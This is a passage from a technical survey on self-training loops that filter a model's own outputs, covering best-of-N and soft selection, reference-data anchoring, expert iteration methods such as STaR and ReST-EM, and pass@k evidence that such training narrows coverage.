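The last column uses another result by Sessa and colleagues, that best-of-N sampling also maximizes a reward with a KL penalty if the reward is ln u and the penalty has weight 1/(N − 1). This reward depends only on an output's rank, so its penalty weights aren't directly comparable with those for soft selection. However, over t rounds the weight falls as 1/t under soft selection and exponentially under best-of-N. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N eventually over-optimizes the reward. Repeated rounds of best-of-N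 quickly become equivalent to a single round with a large N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for KL divergence, which researchers often treated as exact, is only an upper limit. It is nearly exact when every output is so rare that the N samples almost never include duplicates. But if a model has just two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even when the formula gives 5.93.

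A pass-or-fail score limits how far repeated selection can concentrate a distribution. Suppose 1% of the base model's outputs pass and the filter breaks ties at random. One round of best-of-four selection raises the pass rate to 3.9%, and five rounds raise it to 99.997%. With more rounds, the KL divergence from the base model approaches ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and the passing outputs keep their original odds relative to one another. Concentrating the distribution further requires a score that also ranks the passing outputs.

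### Adding reference data to every round

None of these loops has anything to hold it near its starting point. Developers can provide an anchor by adding reference data to every round, either human-made data or outputs from the base model. If the reference data follow p_ref and make up a share α of the training set, then

p_{t+1}(y) = α · p_ref(y) + (1 − α) · q_t(y),

where q_t is the distribution of the selected outputs.

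The first term keeps every output's probability at or above α times its reference probability. With 10% reference data, an output that the filter always rejects still keeps a tenth of its reference probability. A KL penalty of fixed weight sets no such floor, because a low score can reduce an output's probability exponentially.

Even when every output's probability has a floor, the distribution can still shift a lot. In the earlier example, one output starts with a probability of 0.2 and scores one point above the rest. With unlimited candidates, soft selection alone would eventually give it all the probability. Its probability instead settles at 0.44 when half the data are reference data from the base model, and at 0.88 when a tenth are.

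Limiting how far any output's probability can rise requires much more reference data. Selection among K candidates multiplies a probability by at most K. Ferbach and colleagues use this to show that if the reference share α is greater than (K − 1)/K, no output's probability can exceed α/(1 − K(1 − α)) times its reference probability, and the KL divergence from the reference can't exceed the logarithm of that factor. With four candidates and 90% reference data, the factor is 1.5 and the KL limit is 0.41 nats. With four candidates, the guarantee requires more than 75% reference data, which is far more than a developer who wants the model to improve would usually choose.

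Without a filter, a self-training loop can settle at the best fit to the real distribution. Bertrand and colleagues proved this for training sets with up to a third generated data, and Ferbach and colleagues extended the theorem to larger shares. When a filter prefers some outputs to others, the loop no longer settles at the real distribution. The average of exp(r) stays above its starting value by at least a fixed amount, so the real data in the training set limit the shift but don't undo it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment that used classifier confidence as the score, a training set that was two-thirds real images kept the classes roughly equal, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

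Ferbach and colleagues did not prove that such mixed loops converge. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that they do when α exceeds (K − 1)/K. It also gives a formula for the end point with unlimited candidates. In that case, any positive share of reference data is enough if the reference is the base model and the base model gives the top-scoring outputs positive probability. The threshold may therefore reflect the method of proof more than the behaviour of the loop, since it would be odd for a loop to need ever more reference data as K grew and then almost none at infinity. The paper leaves the cases below the threshold open. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) proves a similar result for a system of two models, which converges to a single stable point when the share of real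 data in both is above some level.

### Noisy and conflicting choices

People's ratings vary, so Zhao and colleagues add random variation to every rating. With many candidates, the filter's weight for an output then becomes the average of exp(rating). Variation that is the same for all outputs doesn't change the end point. But if people disagree more about some outputs than others, the disagreement becomes an advantage, because a high rating raises the average more than an equally low one reduces it. For example, an output that everyone rates 0 has a weight of 1, while one that half the raters give +1 and half give −1 has a weight of 1.54. Over five rounds, the second output's probability relative to the first grows almost ninefold.

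Without reference data, the end point is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. Zhao and colleagues prove that if some outputs score almost as well as the best, such a change can move all the probability to a completely different set of outputs. Small changes matter less over a few rounds of soft selection, where a difference of 0.01 in score changes the odds between two outputs by only about 5% in five rounds. They can matter more in best-of-N selection, which depends only on rank. If the two best outputs each start with a probability of 0.001, five rounds with N = 4 give the first 64% and the second 23%. Reversing their order swaps those shares, however close their scores are.

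Enough reference data removes this fragility. With two candidates and 75% reference data, a change of up to 0.02 in any score moves at most half a percentage point of probability. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, however, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulates attackers who target 20% of the preference comparisons, and finds that adding a limited amount of real data does not defend against them.

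Conflicting preferences can sometimes protect diversity. Averaging two groups' scores into one doesn't help, because the loop then concentrates on the outputs with the highest average. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, instead let one group make each choice, picking the first group with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. With many candidates,

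p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) · [q · exp(r_1(y))/Z_1 + (1 − q) · exp(r_2(y))/Z_2],

where Z_1 and Z_2 are the averages of exp(r_1) and exp(r_2) under the current model. As the first group's favourites spread, Z_1 rises and their advantage shrinks. If the second group's favourites become rare, Z_2 falls and they get a larger boost. The two forces can balance, with each group's favourites keeping a share close to the share of choices that the group makes.

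The balance requires the groups to disagree strongly. Suppose there are only two outputs, each group prefers a different one, and the first group makes 70% of the choices. If each group scores its favourite far above the other output, the first group's favourite settles at 70% of the distribution. Its share settles at 76% if the gap in scores is two points and 93% if the gap is one point. If the gap is below about 0.85 points, the first group's favourite eventually makes up the whole distribution.

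The minority also needs enough candidates to choose from. Choosing one of K candidates can raise an output's probability at most K-fold. A group that makes a share m of the choices can therefore multiply the probability of the rare outputs it prefers by little more than mK per round. With two candidates and 30% of the choices, that factor is about 0.6, so those outputs die out even if the group strongly prefers them.

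Falahati and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, with each preference favouring one class. The entropy of the class distribution was 0.03 nats with one preference, 1.10 with two equally frequent ones and 1.69 with five. When the preferences were uneven, with one group making 30% of the choices, entropy was only 0.04, which means that a single class had more than 99% of the images. In theory, well-separated preferences would have left the minority with nearly 30%, for an entropy of at least 0.61. Overlap between the preferences or too few candidates might explain the difference, but the experiment supports the theory mainly for groups of equal influence.

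*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, studies a loop in which a model's owner filters its outputs and the public then filters them again. It proves that no repeated selection of this kind can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and make the result independent of the starting model. Under the 2026 scheme, the result still depends on the starting model. If a group likes all its favourite outputs equally, those outputs keep the relative odds they had in the base model.

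## Expert iteration and self-taught reasoning

With unlimited samples and exact fitting, a pass-or-fail filter has its full effect in one round. Practical algorithms run several rounds because a network can learn a method on problems it already solves and then apply it to problems it could not solve before, producing new solutions that pass the filter in the next round. The best-known algorithms of this kind differ in how they produce candidate solutions, how many they keep per problem, and which weights they start from in each round of training.

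### Search as the expert

Expert iteration began with board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a network to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board with stones. The network, called the apprentice, proposes moves quickly. The expert is a tree search that starts from these proposals and plays out thousands of simulated games. The rules of Hex decide who wins each one, so the search supplies information that the network lacks.

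One round has four steps:

1. The network plays games, and the algorithm takes one position from each game so that the positions are nearly independent.
2. The search runs 10,000 simulations from each position and counts how often it tries each move.
3. A network trains by log-loss to predict the search's choices.
4. The new network guides the search in the next round.

The network influences a search most at the start, before simulated results accumulate. Adding a trained network helped far more than doubling the number of simulations. Search with the network won 97% of its games against plain search, compared with 56% for plain search with twice as many simulations.

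The algorithm keeps every position and replaces the network's choice of move with the search's. The training target can record that choice in two ways. If the search tries three moves 5,000, 4,000 and 1,000 times, the target can put all the probability on the first move, or it can be the full distribution of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Networks trained on either target predicted the move the search tried most about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%. But the network that learned the full distribution was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games between them. Anthony and colleagues also note that later searches need good estimates for moves that the current search does not choose, and a single-move target discards those estimates.

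The basic version resets the network's weights each round and trains on a new set of 243,000 positions. Adding smaller batches to the data from earlier rounds worked better, and keeping all the old data seemed slightly better than keeping only the most recent. The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. It was still improving when training ended.

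### Checking answers instead of searching

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, adapted the loop to written reasoning. It starts with a set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples. With the examples in its prompt, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question. The filter keeps each solution whose final answer is right, without checking the reasoning. The original model then trains on the kept solutions, and the trained model writes the solutions for the next round. Because STaR uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, each question supplies at most one unaided solution per round.

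STaR's results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five choices per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt, 60.0% after fine-tuning to answer directly, and 72.5% with STaR. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger scored 73.0%, but it had been trained to answer without reasoning, so the comparison reflects the value of written reasoning as well as that of the loop. On addition problems with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, while a model trained on 10,000 examples without reasoning steps reached 76.3%. STaR also had more problems to learn from, since it drew a new set of 10,000 each round.

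The plain loop eventually stalls because an unsolved problem contributes nothing to training. With greedy decoding, a problem goes unsolved whenever the model's greedy answer is wrong, even if sampling would often find the right one. Drawing more samples helps only to a point. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 64 attempts have a 6% chance of including a success. The model can still learn to solve such a problem by generalizing from easier ones. On addition, a model trained with the plain loop usually learned to add numbers of a given length only after it could add numbers one digit shorter.

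Zelikman and colleagues introduced rationalization to make use of problems the model fails to solve. The algorithm gives the model the right answer as a hint, and the model generates reasoning that leads to it. The algorithm then removes the hint and trains the model on the solution as if it had been produced without help. With rationalization, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from less than 1% to 32% in one round. On CommonsenseQA, rationalization raised the share of training questions used for training from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%.

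Hints helped much less on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They added only 0.5% of the training questions, and accuracy was 10.7% with hints and 10.1% without them. The final number in a word problem probably gives little information about the steps that lead to it. The model also needs some initial ability, and GPT-2 could not start the loop even on addition.

### Sampling many solutions

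Later methods replaced greedy decoding with random sampling, so one problem could supply several solutions. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does this in a single round. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first trained LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K. Each model then generated 100 solutions per question at temperature 0.7. They removed solutions with wrong answers or faulty calculations and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Finally, they trained the original pre-trained model on these solutions and the human ones.

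After rejection fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reached 41.7% accuracy, compared with 35.9% after training on human solutions alone. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) uses the same term for a different procedure, in which a teacher model such as GPT-4 writes the solutions, so the student no longer learns from its own outputs.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applies self-training to translation, filtering outputs by a graded score instead of an answer key. In a "Grow" step, the model writes many translations of each sentence, and a separate reward model trained on human preferences scores them. Several "Improve" steps then train the model on the translations that score above a threshold, which rises with each step, up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step continues from the latest model at a lower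 learning rate. The original human translations stay in the training pool to limit how far the model drifts.

Rising thresholds remove the natural stopping point of a pass-or-fail filter, because each threshold rejects outputs that passed the last one. On German-to-English translation, the average reward-model score rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and reached 83.1 with a second Grow step. The same reward model filtered the training data, so these figures may overstate the improvement. However, human raters judged ReST's translations better than those of the model trained only on human data.

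*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplified the method for problems with right and wrong answers. Its version, ReST-EM, scores each solution 0 or 1, so every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same solutions and each round has only one Improve step. It uses no human solutions as training targets, and each round starts again from the base model.

| Method | Candidates | What enters the training data | Limit per problem | Where training starts |
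|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration in Hex | One tree search per position | The search's distribution over moves | One position per game | Reset weights |
| STaR | One greedy solution, and one with a hint if that fails | Solutions with the right answer | One | Base model |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 100 sampled solutions | Correct solutions and human solutions | One per list of equations | Base model, for a single round |
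| ReST | Many sampled translations | Translations above a rising threshold, and human translations | No fixed cap | Latest model |
| ReST-EM | 32 sampled solutions in mathematics, 64 in coding | Correct solutions | Ten | Base model |

Search has also returned as a way to find better candidates. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) uses a tree search over partial solutions, guided by a learned score for individual reasoning steps. The solutions it finds then help train both the model and the scorer.

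### Reasoning as a hidden variable

The letters "EM" stand for expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is missing. A question x comes with its right answer a*, but the reasoning z that connects them is missing. As Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, describe it, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could produce it:

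p(a* | x) = Σ_z p(z, a* | x).

There are far too many chains to add up, but any distribution q over chains gives a lower bound:

ln p(a* | x) ≥ Σ_z q(z) · ln[p(z, a* | x) / q(z)].

The two sides are equal when q(z) = p(z | x, a*), the model's own distribution over reasoning chains given that the answer is right. The expectation step sets q to this distribution. The maximization step keeps q fixed and updates the model to raise the bound, which is ordinary log-loss training on chains drawn from q.

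A developer can sample reasoning chains from q by having the model write solutions and discarding those with wrong answers. Generating and filtering is therefore the expectation step, and fine-tuning is the maximization step. When fine-tuning starts, the lower bound equals the current log-probability of the right answer. Fine-tuning raises this bound, so the log-probability of the right answers, averaged over the training problems, never falls.

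This guarantee holds only if the samples represent q accurately, and common sampling settings violate that condition. Greedy decoding gives a single likely chain instead of a random draw. Singh and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7 from the 40 most probable tokens, which also favours likely chains. The guarantee also doesn't cover new problems. It doesn't ensure that the reasoning is sound either, because q includes every chain that ends in the right answer.

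Rationalization fits this account too. A hint lets the model sample chains from a distribution that resembles q, even when unaided sampling would almost never succeed. To match q exactly, the algorithm would have to weight each chain by the ratio of its probability without the hint to its probability with it. STaR gives every chain full weight, so it can train on reasoning that the model would almost never produce without the hint. This is how rationalization gets past the stall, and also why it can bring in reasoning that merely justifies a known answer. In preliminary tests, Singh and colleagues found that rationalization substantially increased the number of solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning, so they left it out of their method.

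In theory, the starting weights don't matter, because the goal of the maximization step is the best fit from any starting point. In practice, training stops early, so a model retrained from the base model each round stays closer to it. Singh and colleagues compared this with continuing from the last round's model. The two did about equally well on APPS, the coding problems that supplied the training data, but restarting from the base did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate coding test.

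### A policy gradient without negative examples

The loop is also a simple form of reinforcement learning. Let s be the probability that the model solves a problem, and give each solution a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The gradient of the expected reward is

∇s = Σ_{correct y} ∇p(y | x) = E[1(y is correct) · ∇ln p(y | x)].

Giving wrong solutions a reward of zero removes them from the average gradient, just as the filter does, and leaves the log-loss gradient on the correct solutions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore describe STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning. The match is exact only for the first training step, and only if training starts from the model that generated the solutions. Standard reinforcement learning keeps drawing new samples as the model changes, whereas STaR and ReST-EM train for many steps on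 samples from an earlier model and restart from the base model each round.

Many reinforcement learning methods also lower the probability of failed attempts by subtracting a baseline from the reward. If the baseline is the success rate s, correct solutions get a weight of 1 − s and wrong ones get −s. The average gradient stays the same, by the zero-gradient argument for unfiltered samples, but the noise is different. If the model always solves a certain problem, the baseline gives every solution a weight of zero, so the problem no longer affects training. Without the baseline, the filter accepts every solution, and the loop becomes unfiltered self-training for that problem, which can narrow the model's distribution without making it more accurate.

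*ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to select promising partial solutions, has the model write new endings for them, and applies reinforcement learning to those endings instead of imitating saved ones. On several coding benchmarks, it outperformed two standard reinforcement learning methods and a version of ReST based on preference training.

### Where the gains stop

Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH training set and 2,342 training problems from APPS. On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. The largest model reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. To check whether several rounds were necessary, they ran a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, which reached 40.3%. Several rounds therefore seem to work better than one larger round, but the differences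 are small. In another test, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000. They suspected random variation but lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

On APPS, the second round worsened performance on the test set, even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted because APPS has only about a third as many training problems as MATH. Filtering programs by whether they pass the training problems' tests does not prevent this, because memorized working programs also pass.

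In Hex, games between copies of the current network produce new positions every round, and the search can improve on the network's move in each one. ReST-EM instead uses the same problems and answer key every round. Once the model solves the problems within its reach, further rounds mostly give it more solutions to problems it has already solved.

Singh and colleagues trained the model on one solution for each of about 5,000 MATH questions, using either human solutions or the model's own correct ones. The model did better when trained on its own solutions. They suggest this is because those solutions are closer to what the model would already write. If so, training on them changes its distribution less, which may also help explain why ReST-EM caused no major losses on a set of general reasoning tasks.

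### How the details shift the distribution

Easy problems supply more accepted solutions unless the algorithm limits them. Suppose the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. With 32 samples per problem, about 29 solutions to the easy problem pass and about three to the hard one. ReST-EM keeps at most ten solutions per problem, which reduces the imbalance from 9:1 to about 3:1. Keeping only one per problem would nearly remove the imbalance, since 32 samples almost always include at least one correct solution to the hard problem.

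A cap also changes what the loop optimizes. Keeping all correct solutions raises the average success rate s, while giving every problem the same weight raises the average of ln s, because ∇ln s is the average log-loss gradient over correct solutions. Raising s from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to ln s, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. A cap therefore shifts training toward harder problems, although it doesn't help with problems that have no accepted solutions.

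For a single problem, greedy decoding narrows the training data the most because it usually produces only the most common correct method, while random sampling preserves the relative odds of the correct methods. Removing duplicates counters this narrowing. If a common method and an unusual one both appear among the samples and the filter keeps one copy of each, they enter the training data in equal numbers.

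A model can produce more correct solutions and still supply less useful training data if many of them are duplicates. Yuan and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA wrote about 53 correct solutions per question, with only 5.25 distinct lists of equations. The 33-billion-parameter model wrote about 89 correct solutions but only 2.78 distinct lists, and training on them did not improve its accuracy, which was 54.6% before and 54.5% after. They attribute the lack of variety to overfitting on the training questions. Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the number of distinct lists to 4.77. Pooling solutions from four smaller models gave 12.84 distinct lists per question, and training on that pool improved the 33-billion-parameter model.

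Sampling more widely can also let in more bad reasoning. On a question with five choices, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If a model reasons soundly on 30% of its attempts and guesses on the rest, 44% of its answers are right, and nearly a third of those come from guesses. Checking answers in later rounds on the same questions can't remove these guessed solutions, because their answers are correct. The same check filters out much more bad reasoning when the task is to add numbers with written steps, because a faulty calculation rarely leads to the right sum.

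Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 gave worse results than greedy decoding, because more solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning. On addition problems, the written steps eventually became meaningless. Yet Yuan and colleagues and Singh and colleagues sampled at 0.7 with good results. Differences in model strength may explain this. GPT-J, the model Zelikman and colleagues used, solved only about 3% of GSM8K problems before training. When sound solutions are that rare, those that reach the right answer by luck can make up a large share of the solutions that pass the filter.

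### Theorem proving and formal specification

A proof checker closes this gap because it verifies every step. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, is therefore well suited to expert iteration. In 2022, Polu and colleagues used expert iteration to train a theorem prover in Lean. According to Zelikman and colleagues, this method depended on sampling many attempts per problem, a separate model that estimated the value of partial proofs, and a starting model already trained on mathematics.

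Researchers still use the method for writing formal specifications, which state in Lean what inputs a program must accept and what counts as a correct output. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B to write specifications and programs from descriptions of coding problems. To pass their check, a file must compile, pass a fixed set of tests, and be judged faithful to the description by other language models.

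They ran three rounds of expert iteration. In each attempt, the model wrote an output and then revised it using error messages and the judges' comments, up to eight times in the first two rounds and up to sixteen in the third. The check accepted 2,268 of 5,239 attempts in the first round, 1,248 of 3,778 in the second and 1,444 of 3,208 in the third. Only 685 of those accepted in the first round passed without repair. Repair thus improves on the model's first attempts, as tree search did in Hex.

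Each training stage restarted from the base model and used all the data collected so far, with at most three samples per problem and task. The table shows pass@4 on 300 held-out problems.

| Training data | Problems | Samples | Specifications | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 2,687 | 7,993 | 30.7% | 38.0% |
| With the first round added | 2,733 | 11,811 | 39.3% | 52.0% |
| With two more rounds and a new source of problems | 3,993 | 19,492 | 47.3% | 48.7% |

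The improvement from the first round is the clearest evidence that the loop works, because the number of problems barely changed. The last row combines two more rounds with over a thousand new problems, so the table can't separate their effects. Results on programs fell slightly. Sampling temperature matters almost as much as a round. The final model scored 47.3% on specifications at a temperature of 0.7 but 40.7% at 0.3.

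This is also only partly self-training, because larger models generated about two thirds of the final training samples. The first two rounds sampled attempts from the same model, and only the third used a model trained on data from earlier rounds.

Training on this data reduced the model's general ability. Its score on AIME 25, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 84.1% to 31.0%, whereas ReST-EM had only small side effects. One likely cause of the drop is that Wang and colleagues shortened the long reasoning in their training data.

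They then used reinforcement learning on further problems, which brought the AIME score back to 69.3%. It also raised the share of specifications that passed on a single attempt from 18.7% to 65.7%, far more than the rounds of imitation had. Some errors still got through the formal check. Two authors reviewed 100 accepted specifications from the models trained with reinforcement learning and confirmed 90 as correct. Lean can verify that a proof follows from a specification, but not that the specification describes the intended problem.

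## New solutions or fewer solutions

Training on checked answers can raise a model's accuracy in two ways. The model may solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only need fewer attempts on problems it could already solve. Researchers disagree about which is more common. Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which can use the same answer keys and unit tests as filtered fine-tuning but usually also lowers the probability of wrong answers.

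### What pass@k can show

Accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) can't distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a base model succeeds on 10% of attempts at half the problems in a test and on 1% of attempts at the other half. Its pass@1 is 5.5%, but its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, is 96%. Suppose also that two trained models both have a pass@1 of 20%. One succeeds on 20% of attempts at every problem, so its pass@256 is almost 100%. The other succeeds on 40% of attempts at the easier half and never solves the harder half, so its pass@256 is 50%.

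On a single problem, a higher success rate means a higher pass@k at every k. If a trained model scores higher at small k and the base model scores higher at large k, training must have lowered the success rate on some problems. Pass@k doesn't measure the variety of solutions to one problem, though, so a model can lose all but one of its methods and keep the same score.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) shows that pass@k responds mainly to changes on problems with a success rate near 1/k, so the choice of k determines which problems count most. If training multiplies every success rate by 1.2, a problem the model solves half the time gains ten percentage points in pass@1 and nothing in pass@512. A problem it solves once in 512 attempts gains almost nothing in pass@1 but about seven points in pass@512.

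### Where the comparison misleads

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k as k grows. On a question with five choices, 16 random guesses include the right answer 97% of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for this by reading solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the model trained with reinforcement learning had one for 23 of its 25. Guessing therefore explains little of the base model's score on GSM8K. The evidence is thinner for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. They could judge only six hard problems for each model, and found sound solutions to five for the base model and four for the trained one.

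Small tests add noise, since one problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME 2024. A finite k also can't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If 256 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. Yue and colleagues also point out that random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution if k were astronomically large. Calling a solution "new" is therefore only clear relative to the number of attempts someone could realistically make.

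Sampling at low temperature also makes unlikely steps rarer, and top-p truncation removes them, so a solution can be missing from the samples even though the model gives it some probability.

### Evidence of narrowing

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, studied repeated filtered fine-tuning on four tests of common sense, mathematics and coding. They first trained each model on reference answers. In every later round, the model generated 50 answers per question and was trained on those with the right final answer. They also tried direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose for several rounds. On GSM8K, filtered fine-tuning raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy by 12.3 points to 53.9%.

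They then judged each version of another model, Mistral-7B, by its single most likely answer, and took the problems that later versions solved and the first-round version did not. Given 64 attempts, the first-round model solved nearly all of them. These problems had looked newly solvable only because one attempt is a poor test of what a model can do. The result means less for the common-sense questions, which have five choices each, because 64 attempts could include the right answer by chance.

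The later models' solutions were also less varied by every measure Wu and colleagues used: word sequences, sentence meaning and, for GSM8K, the equations in each solution. Filtered fine-tuning on GSM8K lowered accuracy on a separate set of algebra problems. Preference training raised that accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems.

An experiment with an exact check also found narrowing in pass@k. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) had a four-billion-parameter Qwen model write short programs that transform text, such as one that extracts a name from an email address. The model saw two examples of each transformation, and a program passed only if it also worked on hidden examples. The starting model had already been trained on such tasks. It then went through two rounds of fine-tuning, each using only the programs that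 passed in that round.

| Test of 200 tasks | Model | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easier | After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | Before self-training | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Harder | After two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Strozzi repeated the training four times, and each time the starting model solved more problems than the trained model on both tests when each had 64 attempts per problem. Yet the number of distinct correct programs collected per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05. A loop can therefore gather more varied training data while the model becomes able to solve fewer problems. The experiment used one small model and one kind of task, so it shows that narrowing can happen even with a perfect check, but not that it must.

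Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in reinforcement learning, across mathematics, coding and image-based problems. They mostly compared published models with their base models. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more of the Minerva problems nearly every time, but there were also more that it never solved.

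Reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy, so Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs had the same entropy as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. They also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the choice made little difference. Training on solutions from a stronger model did raise the whole pass@k curve, which is unsurprising because those solutions add outside information.

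They conclude that reinforcement learning of this kind does not teach new reasoning. The pass@k curves support the narrower claim that these training runs reduced coverage at the budgets tested. Their other main evidence is that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions, but that analysis used only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model per problem.

### Why likely solutions gain most

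Lean proofs rule out lucky guesses, so He and colleagues used them to look for the cause of narrowing. They trained a theorem prover on 9,600 problems with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several attempts at each problem (32 in this study), then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model did much better than the base model with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with large numbers of attempts, in a test that went up to 512.

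He and colleagues then ranked the correct proofs of each of 800 training problems by their probability before training, and checked which had become more likely after it. The most probable proofs usually had, but the least probable, which matter most for pass@k at large k, almost never had. They call this rank bias. They argue that nothing in GRPO's objective favours likely proofs, and suspect that the bias comes from the optimizer, the procedure that turns the objective into changes in the weights.

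Such a bias can arise because a pass-or-fail filter preserves the relative odds of correct solutions only if the model fits the filtered data exactly, which a single training step does not achieve. Suppose the model stores one score per output and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. The gradient of the success rate s with respect to the score of a correct output with probability p is then p(1 − s). If one correct solution is four times as likely as another, a gradient step therefore raises its score by four times as much.

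For example, suppose a common proof has probability 0.4, a rare one has 0.1, and the remaining 0.5 is spread thinly over many wrong attempts. A gradient step of size 1 raises the success rate from 50% to 54%, but while the common proof's probability rises to 0.447, the rare one's falls to 0.096. In a real network, outputs share weights, so this can be only part of the explanation.

He et al. countered the bias by giving less likely correct proofs a larger reward, within a range from 0.75 to almost 1. This substantially improved results at large numbers of attempts but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. Taking more training steps on each batch also helped, because GRPO stops raising an output's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, so the later steps act on the rarer proofs.

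These versions also had a stronger KL penalty, which He and colleagues found helpful but not sufficient. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding a much weaker KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. A KL penalty therefore isn't a dependable way to protect coverage.

Another possible remedy is to train only on wrong answers, by lowering their probability. According to *CoRPO* (2025), Zhu and colleagues found in reinforcement learning experiments that this improved pass@k at every k, while rewarding only correct answers reduced diversity. The difference is surprising at first because the two methods have the same average gradient, by the zero-gradient argument.

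The difference must therefore come from finite samples or from what happens after the first step. Suppose a model gives two correct programs probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and one wrong program 0.5. If a batch contains only the common correct program, raising its score by one lowers the rare one from 0.1 to 0.059. If the batch contains only the wrong program, lowering its score by one raises the rare correct program to 0.146 and keeps the odds between the two correct programs at four to one. Rewarding correct programs therefore makes the balance between them drift with every sample.

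Penalties can also narrow a distribution. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that slightly raising one token's score reduces entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the current entropy, and increases entropy if it is below. Lowering the score has the opposite effect. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the threshold is about 0.36, so penalizing the first would increase entropy, but penalizing either of the others would reduce it. Training on wrong answers should therefore help most when the model's mistakes are also its most likely outputs.

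### Both methods on one task

*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared expert iteration with reinforcement learning on shortening Lean proofs. Expert iteration started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained for Lean but not for this task. In each round, the model wrote four shorter versions of each of 145,000 proofs. It then trained on the shortest version that Lean accepted, if it was at least a fifth shorter than the original. In the next round, the model tried to shorten the results further. Reinforcement learning started from the model that had completed two rounds of expert iteration and used a variant of GRPO, with the share of the proof removed as the reward.

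The table shows the average reduction in length on proofs from two benchmarks, for a single attempt and for the best of 32.

| Training | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
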